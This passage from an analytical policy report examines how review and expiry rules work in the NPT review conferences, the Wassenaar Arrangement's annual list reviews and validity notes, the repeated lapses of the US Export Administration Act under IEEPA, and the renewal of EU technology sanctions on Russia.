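The most ambitious reform proposed in 2026 would have made the five nuclear-weapon states answer questions about the national reports they already submit on what they have done to carry out the treaty. Under the third revision of the draft, each state would have had a session at every review conference to discuss its report with the other members, and UN officials would have collected questions beforehand. The final version limited the sessions to the next review cycle, removed the reference to "interactive discussion", and made the meetings private. Elbahtimy reports that many non-nuclear states blamed these changes on lobbying by the nuclear powers.

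On 21 May, the Netherlands read out a plan from 31 mostly European states to change the timetable (United Nations, 2026). They proposed two preparatory meetings instead of three, with the second much closer to the conference, and a review in 2030 to make up some of the time lost to the pandemic. They also wanted an agenda that carried over between meetings and a standing bureau of chairs to provide continuity. Rauf objects that fewer preparatory meetings would have quietly amended the 1995 decision and left less time to question the nuclear powers. The plan did not win consensus, and the next conference will meet in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

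On the last afternoon, the United States tried to save the seven paragraphs on the review process by moving them into a separate decision. Japan agreed, but China and Russia refused, with China calling the move selective treatment of a package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Reforming the consensus process also requires consensus, so governments that are content with weak reviews can block it.

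Hartwell and Spilman had suggested a way around this before the conference. They argued that Article VIII.3 does not require one comprehensive document, so members could adopt separate decisions as in 1995, record disagreements beside a short agreed text as in 2010, or let groups of states make their own commitments. These formats would prevent a dispute over one country from blocking agreement on everything else. They would not overcome a refusal like China's, because China rejected the separation itself, and group commitments would bind only the states that made them.

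### A separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons

States dissatisfied with the pace of disarmament had meanwhile written their own treaty. After the 2015 conference failed, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By November 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

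States could join the ban treaty without leaving the NPT, so its supporters could register their dissatisfaction and keep the older treaty's protection. They also no longer needed the nuclear powers' consent. The ban treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. The declaration rejected nuclear deterrence. The members also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

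Agreement on the ban came more easily because its strongest opponents were absent. All nine nuclear-armed states are outside the ban, as are the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). The ban cannot oblige any of them to disarm. So far it has given the non-nuclear states little extra leverage in NPT reviews, where France resisted even a neutral mention of it, though the final draft of 2026 kept a factual reference.

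### Does repeated failure matter?

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Elbahtimy supports this view by arguing that a treaty depends on the political authority its members grant it as well as on its text, and that members who cannot agree on what the treaty is for will invest less in it. He rejects the argument that the treaty's daily operation continues regardless, calling it self-soothing. Bandarra and Wunderlich (2026), in *When the Cornerstone Cracks*, see unresolved issues gradually shifting to other forums, as happened with the Middle East zone and the ban treaty.

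Inspections and the ban on acquiring weapons have nevertheless continued through every failed review. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is pessimistic about the review process but acknowledges that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Agreement at a conference is also a poor predictor of progress. The nuclear powers abandoned the 13 steps within five years, whereas proposals from the failed conference of 1990 later helped to shape stronger IAEA inspections. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in 2003, less than three years after the most successful review.

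If each conference had needed consensus to renew the treaty, Russia could have ended it in 2022, and Iran or the United States could have done so in 2026. Keeping the review separate from expiry removed that danger. A majority rule like the one in Article X.2 would have done the same, since the treaty would almost certainly have continued under it. The separation also makes failure less serious and so, presumably, more common. Governments might have compromised over a single clause on Iran if the treaty had been at stake. The record is too short to test this. Members agreed on a final document at two of the four reviews before 1995 and at two of the six since, and the earlier reviews did not decide the treaty's survival either.

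Failed review conferences have so far done the clearest damage to disarmament. Non-nuclear states have precise obligations that inspectors can check, and these do not depend on a final document. Article VI requires the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith, so their opponents have relied on review conferences to turn that into specific steps. When a conference fails, the duty to negotiate stays vague. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed on the final evening that all legal commitments were still in force. She warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep honouring theirs if the nuclear powers did not disarm.

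## Annual list reviews in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use items, reviews its control lists every year and nearly always changes something, whereas NPT members review their treaty every five years and often agree on nothing. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which 17 states restricted exports to the communist bloc from 1950. CoCom members could veto one another's exports, a power that Wassenaar members lack, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994 but kept using its lists in their national controls until they had a successor. The new arrangement began work in 1996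 with 33 members, including Russia.

The founding rules require members to review the lists regularly in light of new technology and experience, but they set no expiry date for the lists. Members take every decision by consensus. Each government applies the lists through its own law and decides alone whether to approve an export.

### From national proposal to national law

A change to the lists begins as a proposal from one government. Members submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That review added an entry on technology for supersonic flight.

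National specialists examine the proposals in the Experts Group, with help from technical working groups. WikiLeaks' *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA559* (2008), a leaked American report, describes how a working group on low-light sensors recommended four changes, all of which the Experts Group approved. The Experts Group also approved another group's three new controls, which brought the common list into line with controls the United States already applied on its own.

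The plenary, where every member has a seat, usually meets in December. It adopted the supersonic entry at the meeting that ended on 1 December 2022, but this did not yet bind any exporter. The United States added that year's decisions to its regulations on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). By then the next annual review was almost over. A proposal that misses one plenary must wait a year for the next, and adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

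If the members do not agree, the previous year's list stays in force. In 2020, the arrangement cancelled all its meetings because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists continued to apply, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. If the entries had needed renewal every December, the controls would have lapsed.

The same default applies to removals. One government can keep an item on the list after the other 41 have decided it is harmless, and exporters must then keep applying for licences while their customers wait. It is hard to tell how often this happens because members keep their discussions confidential and announce only what they have agreed.

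Members also assess the arrangement as a whole. In the first assessment, in 1999, they concluded that its objectives were still valid and left the founding document unchanged. NTI says these assessments happen every four years and lists others in 2007 and 2011. They have led to new guidelines, such as advice in 2011 on how companies should organise their compliance, but the arrangement would continue without them.

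### An encryption limit with an end date

Members can attach an expiry date, called a validity note, to a single list entry. The best-known example concerned encryption, which scrambles data with a secret key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try.

Until 1998 the Wassenaar rules exempted mass-market encryption software from control, although Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States controlled it anyway (Koops, *Crypto Law Survey*, 2005). In December 1998 the members limited the exemption to mass-market products with keys no longer than 64 bits. For software, this limit was to expire on 3 December 2000 unless every member agreed to renew it (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes*). Most members had not previously controlled such software, which may be why they accepted the limit only for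 a trial period.

The 1998 list also set expiry or review dates for several other entries. The control on diamond-like carbon technology ran for less than a year, and the members could extend it one year at a time. A control on some computer software was renewable two years at a time. For one category of computers, the members promised only to review the entry six months after it took effect, taking account of what buyers were acquiring, and the entry would continue regardless of the outcome.

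The members met in Bratislava on 30 November and 1 December 2000, two days before the encryption deadline, and dropped the 64-bit limit along with its validity note. Under the renewal rule, any one member opposed to the limit could have ended it for software by refusing to renew it.

The deadline probably affected the timing more than the result. In January 2000 the United States had relaxed its own encryption controls, which weakened the position of governments that wanted strict rules, according to a survey that year by EPIC, an American privacy group. The members also lifted the limit for mass-market hardware, although the expiry date covered only software. The hardware limit would have stayed in force if they had done nothing, so they evidently wanted it gone.

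Even then, exporters did not benefit immediately. Koops notes that Wassenaar decisions have no direct legal effect, and the EU did not delete the 64-bit limit from its own regulation until March 2001.

Validity notes can also be a step towards a permanent control. Brockmann reports that in 2022 the members removed the notes from entries on sub-orbital craft, technology for lawful interception of communications, and digital investigation tools. This made the controls indefinite, as the 1995 extension did with the NPT. Russia joined the consensus for this change nine months after invading Ukraine. If these notes had the same renewal rule as those of 1998, Russia could have let the controls expire by refusing to renew them.

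### An intrusion-software entry without one

In December 2013 the members added controls on internet surveillance systems and on "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to governments that abuse human rights, according to the Wikipedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Technology companies objected that the wording was too broad. Security researchers routinely send one another code that exploits a flaw so that somebody can fix it, and the new entry could have required licences for some of those exchanges.

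This entry seems to have had no end date, so its critics needed every member's consent to change it. In May 2015 BIS proposed US rules to apply the entry. In March 2016 the US government changed its position and accepted that the members would have to renegotiate the text. The members narrowed the entry in December 2017, exempting technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

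The critics therefore waited four years for a partial exemption, while opponents of the encryption limit had it removed entirely after two. The default outcome is one likely reason. But by 2000 few governments still wanted to restrict mass-market encryption, while the case for controlling surveillance tools remained strong in 2017. National discretion also made the delay less harmful to American researchers, because the United States could postpone its own rules while it sought better wording.

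### Reviews since the invasion of Ukraine

The 2022 plenary updated the entries on high-performance computers and lasers and added an entry on submarine motors as well as the supersonic entry. Proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) were still pending. Brockmann expected these to take longer regardless of relations between Russia and the West, partly because it is hard to describe a new technology in terms that will not soon be obsolete.

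At the December 2024 plenary, the members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal alloy powders used in advanced 3D printing. They also clarified several entries, including one on a material for making semiconductors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). NTI reports that they also updated the controls on intrusion software, an update that the chair's statement does not mention.

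The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. The members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The members, including Russia, could therefore still reach consensus on loosening controls. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no result had appeared by 5 December.

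The chairs' statements do not list rejected proposals. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of 2025, attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin, says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022. That is too strong, because members agreed on new controls in 2022 and 2024. The items that other members have since adopted without Russia suggest that the dispute is mainly about quantum computing and advanced chipmaking.

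Russia had an obvious motive to oppose new entries. Western governments were using the regimes' lists to help decide what to stop selling it, so any entry Russia approved might become another item it could not buy. CSIS notes that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that any expulsion would need a unanimous vote, including Russia's.

### Adding items without consensus

Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls nationally. According to CSIS, France restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology in February 2024, and Britain, Canada, Italy and Japan were among those that introduced similar measures over the next seven months. In September 2024 the United States added its own controls on quantum and chipmaking technology, with an exception for countries that had equivalent ones. The exception gave governments a reason to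 copy the American controls without a vote in Vienna. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

National lists work badly inside the EU because goods move freely between its members. A company could send an item from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. EU law partly remedies this by letting one member state require licences for items on another's national list. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists for that purpose, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). But each government chooses whether to require such licences, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the national lists of seven EU members may differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

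The Commission wanted a single list, but Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or by treaty. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that in May 2024, EU ministers asked for more analysis of a law for "temporarily introducing new items" that Russia was blocking.

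On 23 May 2025 the EU member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) explains why the Commission treated these commitments as sufficient under Article 17(1) of the existing law, although the arrangement had not added the items to its own list. This is a generous reading of the article, since the commitments came only from EU governments and one of them, Cyprus, does not belong to the arrangement. The Commission amended the EU list on 8 September. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states blocked the measure during the two-month objection period, and it took effect on 15 November.

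The new entries covered quantum computers and their cooling equipment, along with lithography, etching and other chipmaking machines, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. They also covered some advanced chips that users can reprogram. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) notes that Britain planned similar entries for 16 December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that the EU's 2025 update was the first time since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 that the Commission had acted without international consensus, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025).

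In September 2026 the Commission used the method again. That update combined changes agreed in the international regimes in 2025 with further commitments by EU members. It added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update was to take effect after another two-month scrutiny period.

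The 2025 regulation did not adopt the ministers' idea of temporary additions. Its two articles replace the list and bring it into force, and neither sets an end date for the items that lacked international agreement. An expiry date would have suited these items, because the EU adopted them as a substitute for a decision that the arrangement might still make. Without one, the Commission has to amend the list again to remove them.

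This method also works better for tightening controls than for loosening them. EU governments can commit to controlling more than the Wassenaar list requires, even when Wassenaar members are deadlocked. But if Russia, or any other member, blocks a removal, the item stays on the list and the EU remains committed to controlling it. A government can still issue licences for the item generously, but the exporter has to apply.

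### What importing states gain

Most importing states are not members of the Arrangement. None of the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out is a member. To join, a state must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, meet standards on non-proliferation and export controls, and get the consent of every existing member. India was the last state to join, in 2017.

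The arrangement publishes its lists and briefs non-members on changes. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), its head of secretariat, calls the lists "a public good" and mentions regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Some non-members also use the lists as a model, and CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the states with similar controls. A buyer can look up the exact threshold above which an item needs a licence, and usually has some warning before the threshold changes because national governments take months to apply a change.

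The reviews have also freed some goods from control. In 1998 the members dropped controls on widely available civil telecommunications equipment, and in 2000 they agreed to look at computer and microprocessor controls "with a view to further liberalisation". Companies in the supplier states wanted the sales and could press their own governments, so importing states did not need a vote. This helps importing states only when a supplier's commercial interests match theirs. Importing states cannot propose a removal, and if one fails they have no official way to learn who blocked it or why.

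The list is also a poor guide to whether a licence will be granted, which matters more to someone financing a data centre. Two members can treat the same buyer differently. For the more sensitive items, members tell one another about refusals, normally within 60 days, so a buyer refused by one member can expect the others to know. Another member may still approve essentially the same sale, but if it does so within three years of the refusal, it has to notify the others.

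Deadlock has weakened the main benefit, a single set of thresholds across most major supplier countries. A buyer of quantum or chipmaking equipment now has to follow American, European and Japanese rules that may change at different times. The buyer may find a supplier country with looser rules, at least until that country adopts matching controls to qualify for the American exception. Buyers of AI chips never had much protection from the Wassenaar review, because the United States created the 3A090 entry on its own authority and can change it without consulting the other members.

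A validity note would give importing states a firmer assurance than a yearly review, since a single sympathetic member could end the restriction by withholding consent to renew it. Its value would still depend on each supplier, because any member could control an item on its own after the entry lapsed. Before 1998, five members controlled mass-market encryption software that the common rules exempted.

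## The repeated lapse of the US Export Administration Act

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the legal basis for American controls on dual-use exports. It lapsed six times between 1983 and 2001, the last time permanently. Exporters still needed licences during the lapses because each president kept the controls in force under emergency powers. In 2018 Congress replaced the Act with a law that has no expiry date.

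### A temporary law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. In the 1979 Act, Congress let the president restrict exports to protect national security, pursue foreign policy, or keep scarce goods at home. The Commerce Department issued the licences and kept the control list, which covered about 2,400 items by 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes limits on these powers. The department was supposed to drop a national security control if the target countries could get a comparable product elsewhere, unless the president objected. Foreign policy controls ended after a year unless the president renewed them.

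The Act itself also had an end date, like earlier export control laws. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit explained why in *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001), citing a 1977 House report: "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed".

Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export control law in 1949 and renewed it seven times between 1951 and 1965 with little trouble and largely without amendment, because the perceived Soviet threat had hardly changed. Renewals grew more contentious from the late 1960s. Trade had become more important to the economy, and members who wanted more exports clashed with members who feared arming an adversary.

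### Six lapses

The 1979 Act originally ran to 30 September 1983. The next day, Congress extended it by two weeks, and the first substantial gap began when that extension ended. The dates below come from the U.S. Code's *Termination date* (2014), which records every change.

| Authority ran out | Congress restored it | Gap | Next end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 1983 | 5 December 1983 | 52 days | 29 February 1984, then 30 March 1984 |
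| 30 March 1984 | 12 July 1985 | 15 months | 30 September 1989, then 30 September 1990 |
| 30 September 1990 | 27 March 1993 | 2½ years | 30 June 1994 |
| 30 June 1994 | 5 July 1994 | 5 days | 20 August 1994 |
| 20 August 1994 | 13 November 2000 | 6 years and 3 months | 20 August 2001 |
| 20 August 2001 | Never; a new law replaced the Act on 13 August 2018 | 17 years | None |

Congress changed the end date eight times, but only twice before the authority ran out, in February 1984 and August 1988. Some extensions achieved very little. The one operative sentence of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-277* (1994) moved the date from 30 June to 20 August. The Senate passed the law on the last possible day, and President Clinton signed it five days late.

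The Act was out of force for about 27 of the 35 years between its original end date and its repeal. The Congressional Research Service dates the first expiry to 1989 in one passage and 1990 in another, but Congress had let the Act lapse twice before either date.

### How presidents kept the controls in force

The fallback was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019), Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and then IEEPA to limit emergency powers, after committees found that the country had been under a state of emergency for over four decades.

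Each time, presidents declared the lapse itself an emergency. In *Executive Order 12444* of 14 October 1983, Reagan (1983) declared that, in light of the Act's expiration, foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology had become "an unusual and extraordinary threat". The order kept the existing regulations in force. Five months later, when the Act was about to lapse again, White House lawyers reviewed a second order. A memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Export Administration* describes the papers as "substantively identical" to October's and notes no legal problem. Reagan (1984) repeated the finding almost word for word in *Executive Order 12470*. In the accompanying message to Congress, Reagan (1984) promised to end the order once Congress renewed the Act.

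An emergency of this kind lasts a year unless the president continues it. Reagan (1985) did so the following March, explaining that Congress had still not replaced the Act. The president could therefore renew the controls under IEEPA by signing a notice, whereas both houses of Congress had to pass any extension of the Act.

Presidents also had to report to Congress every six months on what they had done and spent, but these reports were a poor substitute for a vote. In his report on the 1983 lapse, Reagan stated that the controls had continued "in the normal course" and had cost nothing extra. Bush (2002), in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency*, reported spending $28,648,000 in the six months to February 2002, mostly on salaries, operating costs and overheads. Reagan seems to have counted only additional spending and Bush the ordinary cost of running the system, so Congress could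 learn little from either figure about what the lapse had cost.

A national emergency declared during a lapse could continue after Congress revived the Act. Congress revived it in November 2000, but the 1994 emergency continued until President Bush ended it in April 2001. He had sent Congress the last report on that emergency in February (Bush, 2001, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency*). Four months after ending the emergency, he had to declare a new one.

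During the lapse that began in 1994, officials changed the export rules as well as preserving them. President Clinton issued an executive order that set a new procedure for reviewing licences, and the Commerce Department reorganised its export regulations. Controls on powerful computers changed most. In 1995 exporters needed a licence to send China and certain other countries any computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, a measure that preceded today's TPP. By January 2002 the threshold had risen to 190,000 million. Applications to export computers fell from more than 11,000 in 1993 to 14 in 2003.

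Foreign buyers therefore gained a good deal in these years, but from decisions by American officials, not from the expiry date. A company that had waited until 21 August 2001 to buy without a licence would still have needed one. An end date on a control reassures an importing state only if the supplier government cannot keep the control going under another law.

### What the lapses cost

The weaker penalties were the easiest harm to measure. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) compares the maximum penalties under the two laws. The last column shows the changes Congress made in October 2007.

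| Maximum penalty | 1979 Act | IEEPA in 2003 | IEEPA from October 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | $10,000, or $100,000 where national security controls were involved | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Criminal, individuals | $250,000 and 10 years in prison | $50,000 and 10 years | $1 million and 20 years |
| Criminal, firms | $1 million or five times the value of the exports | $50,000 | $1 million |

Before 2007, a lapse of the 1979 Act cut the maximum criminal fine by at least 95% for firms that deliberately broke the rules. If Congress had revived the Act unchanged after 2007, it would have lowered the maximum civil fine and raised the maximum criminal fine only for firms with large illegal shipments.

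The Commerce Department's enforcement agents lost their police powers whenever the Act lapsed. To keep working as law enforcement officers, they had to become special deputy US marshals, which took time and money away from investigations. IEEPA also did not explicitly authorise the Act's rules against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries.

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in 1999 that the lapse also weakened American diplomacy. The United States was urging Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and China to strengthen their export control laws even though its own had expired. Nobody quantified this damage, and it probably mattered less than the lost penalties.

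### The court cases

Judges accepted early on that a president could keep the controls themselves in force. The Eleventh Circuit cites a 1987 ruling by another appeal court upholding criminal convictions for offences committed in April 1985, when the regulations rested on IEEPA alone. Later litigants asked whether an emergency order could also preserve the rest of the Act, starting with its secrecy rule.

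Section 12(c) of the 1979 Act made licence applications confidential, mainly to protect exporters' business. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records that a statute exempts from disclosure, but a presidential order is not a statute. Two Florida newspapers asked for details of every licence to export to Cuba from 1996 to 1999, when the Act had lapsed. In June 2000 a federal judge in Tampa ruled that a presidential order could not keep the licences secret, according to *Export license holders no longer secret, court holds* (2000), from the press-freedom group RCFP.

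The government appealed, and while the appeal was pending Congress renewed the Act by replacing "1994" with "2001" in the text. Senator Phil Gramm said the change would protect licence information from the intervening years "as if there had been no interruption of authority". In January 2001 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Tampa ruling. The judges reasoned that Congress had written the secrecy rule, given the president the means to extend it, and kept it at every renewal. They thought it "truly nonsensical" to publish records from the gap while protecting identical ones from before and after it.

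The Wisconsin Project, a nuclear arms control group, brought a similar case over licence data and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM*, 2003). Judge Rogers wrote for the majority, and Judge Randolph dissented. In both rulings, the courts inferred what Congress wanted partly from years in which it had not acted, and that inference became harder to defend as the last lapse continued. In a later case, the digital-rights group EFF argued that more than a decade of inaction had made the earlier rulings inapplicable (EFF, 2014).

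The government lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010). The Commerce Department had fined Micei, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 and barred it from American exports for five years over transactions in 2003. The department told the company to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the 1979 Act provided. The court held that only Congress can give a federal court jurisdiction, that the provision had expired with the rest of the Act, and that nothing in IEEPA let the president restore it. Micei had to start again in a district court.

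After nearly eight years of running the system under IEEPA, the department had sent a company to the wrong court, but the practical effect was modest because the fine and the regulations stood. The case ended in October 2012 with a settlement in which Micei agreed to complete two compliance audits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *In the Matter of* (2012).

### Why Congress did not renew the Act

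Congress had many bills to renew or change the act. A renewal failed in 1984 when negotiators from the two houses could not agree. In 1996 the House passed an overhaul that the Senate never voted on. Senator Michael Enzi, who led the next two attempts, counted 12 efforts to change the law since 1994.

One explanation is that supporters of trade and supporters of security each blocked what the other wanted. Enzi's 1999 bill would have removed national security controls from mass-market products, which are sold in large volumes to many buyers. Computer and aerospace companies thought it pointless to restrict goods that anyone could buy elsewhere. Opponents replied that almost any product could qualify, including parts for weapons. In *The Export Administration Act*, Fergusson (2003) calls this dispute one of the most intractable obstacles in the negotiations.

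The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 20–0, but the chairmen of four other committees then used holds, a Senate procedure for delaying a bill, to keep it from a vote. When a reporter asked Senator Fred Thompson whether he was partly responsible for the bill's failure, he answered, "Let's just say that truth and justice were served". A log that Enzi put into the Congressional Record (2001) lists months of letters, meetings and cancelled meetings in 2000. His opponents raised 18 issues and complained that the sponsors would concede four at most.

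Enzi's second bill came much closer to becoming law. President Bush, the National Association of Manufacturers and the heads of Dell, IBM and Intel supported it. It would have raised the maximum criminal fine for a firm to at least $5 million. The Senate passed it 85 to 14 on 6 September 2001, two weeks after the old Act lapsed and five days before the attacks of 11 September.

The House International Relations Committee had already added 35 amendments to a nearly identical bill. In March 2002, the Armed Services Committee amended it again to give the Defense Department more say, and approved it 44 to 6. The Bush administration strongly opposed both committees' changes. The full House never voted on the bill.

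This history explains why Congress could not agree on a new law, but not why it left the old one expired. Congress could have extended the old law's expiry date while it kept debating, as it did in 1993, 1994 and 2000. The other explanation is that IEEPA made a lapse cause so little disruption that Congress had no need to hurry. Jonathan Bingham, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearings on emergency economic powers (House Committee on International Relations, 1977), raised this problem before Congress passed IEEPA. He said at those hearings that one reason Congress had let export control laws expire so often was that it could fall back on an older emergency law, the Trading with the Enemy Act. Congress then replaced that fallback with a similar one, IEEPA.

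Lapses require some disagreement over the law as well as a fallback. Presidents could already restrict exports under the Trading with the Enemy Act in the 1950s and early 1960s, yet Congress renewed the export law with little dispute. Thompson argued in 2001 that if he was wrong, a few companies would wait a few extra days for a licence, whereas if Enzi was wrong, the harm could be serious. Thompson risked little by refusing to compromise, because IEEPA could keep the existing controls in place if the bill was blocked. Without IEEPA, blocking every bill would have ended the controls, and he would have needed a law more than the exporters did.

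The renewal of 2000 is the best evidence that the fallback mattered. Senators were as divided as before, and Enzi's first bill had already failed. But the Tampa ruling in June meant that IEEPA might no longer protect exporters' records, which worried the companies that wanted looser controls. Congress passed an extension within five months, after failing to do so for six years. EFF argued in its brief that Congress acted because of the pending court cases. EFF was a litigant and had an interest in that reading, but Gramm's statement supports it, and President Clinton also mentioned confidentiality when he signed the law.

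By August 2001 there was no longer pressure to renew the Act, because the Eleventh Circuit had ruled in January that the emergency order protected the records. The House passed another temporary extension that November, but the Senate did not take it up. The Senate may have been busy with the response to the September attacks, or supporters of Enzi's bill may have feared that another extension would weaken the case for the bill. Either way, senators could drop the extension without ending any controls.

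Congress and later presidents then made it easier to keep relying on IEEPA. Congress raised IEEPA's penalties in 2007, which removed one of the main arguments for renewing the Export Administration Act, although it may have done so because IEEPA also covers economic sanctions. In 2010 the Obama administration planned a three-phase overhaul of export controls and left the parts that needed legislation until the last phase. The Act also set no further deadline for renewal once it had expired. After August 2001 the only recurring deadline was the anniversary of the emergency, when the president alone had to act.

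### The permanent law of 2018

Congress finally replaced the Act with the Export Control Reform Act, which it attached to the annual defence authorisation bill. On 13 August 2018, the new law repealed the section containing the old end date (U.S. Code, 2019). Existing regulations and licences were to remain in effect until officials changed or revoked them. The 2018 Act requires an annual report to Congress on how the government has used it, instead of setting an expiry date. This reporting duty is weaker than a mandatory periodic review because no control depends on what Congress does with the report.

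Fergusson and Shuey's comparison of the 2001 bills shows that the Senate version, backed by Enzi and his colleagues, would have expired in September 2004 unless the president reported on how the controls were working and proposed reforms, or certified that the law was satisfactory. The House version would have expired in December 2005 regardless. Under the Senate version, the president would have had to account for the system to keep the law in force, but Congress would not have had to vote again.

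The permanent law gave the controls a firmer legal basis, because officials no longer had to rely on an emergency to run them and Congress had endorsed the regulations itself instead of leaving judges to infer its wishes. But exporters lost a way to challenge penalties in court. During the lapse, as *Micei* confirmed, they could do so under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on judicial review of federal agencies. The 1979 Act had mostly excluded such challenges, and the 2018 Act excludes them again.

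FedEx paid $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle charges that it had carried goods for customers who lacked the necessary licences. It then sued, arguing that the Commerce Department could not hold a carrier liable for helping a violation it did not know about. The D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). The court explained that FedEx could not bring an ordinary challenge and had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, a type of claim it called "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

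The deadlines Congress gave up had rarely produced a decision and had never ended the controls. But the 1979 Act's end date did lead committees to examine the whole system in hearings and negotiations, even when no law resulted. Committees can still hold such hearings at any time, but no deadline now obliges them to. To narrow the president's powers, or to direct how he uses them, as recent bills on chip exports would, Congress has to amend the 2018 Act. The president can veto an amendment, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

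## Technology sanctions that one state can refuse to renew

American export controls outlived their statute because each president could keep them in force without anyone else's agreement. The European Union's ban on selling chips and other technology to Russia, by contrast, ends on a set date unless every member state agrees to renew it. They have always agreed, although Hungary used the deadlines to bargain. The United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea also needed regular renewal, and Russia ended it by vetoing its renewal in 2024.

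### The legal link between the two EU laws

The technology ban is one of the EU's sectoral sanctions, which restrict whole areas of trade with Russia, such as finance, energy and dual-use items. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the two laws behind these sanctions on 31 July 2014. *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014) banned the export of dual-use items to Russia for military use or to military buyers. As a foreign-policy act, it requires unanimity. Regulation 833/2014 turns the decision's trade and financial bans into law that binds companies directly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the member states extended the ban to most civilian buyers and added many ordinary electronic components, including semiconductors.

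Ministers can adopt a regulation of this kind by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. Under the Council of the EU's *Sanctions Guidelines* (2018), they have to repeal the regulation when the decision lapses or immediately afterwards, so a government that refuses to renew the decision can also end a regulation it could not have blocked alone. The guidelines advise against giving the regulation its own end date, because governments sometimes renew the decision at the last minute and the bans might then lapse while officials amended the regulation.

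The guidelines also set a policy that sanctions should normally continue until they have met their objectives. But the decision expires unless ministers renew it, whether or not Russia has changed its behaviour.

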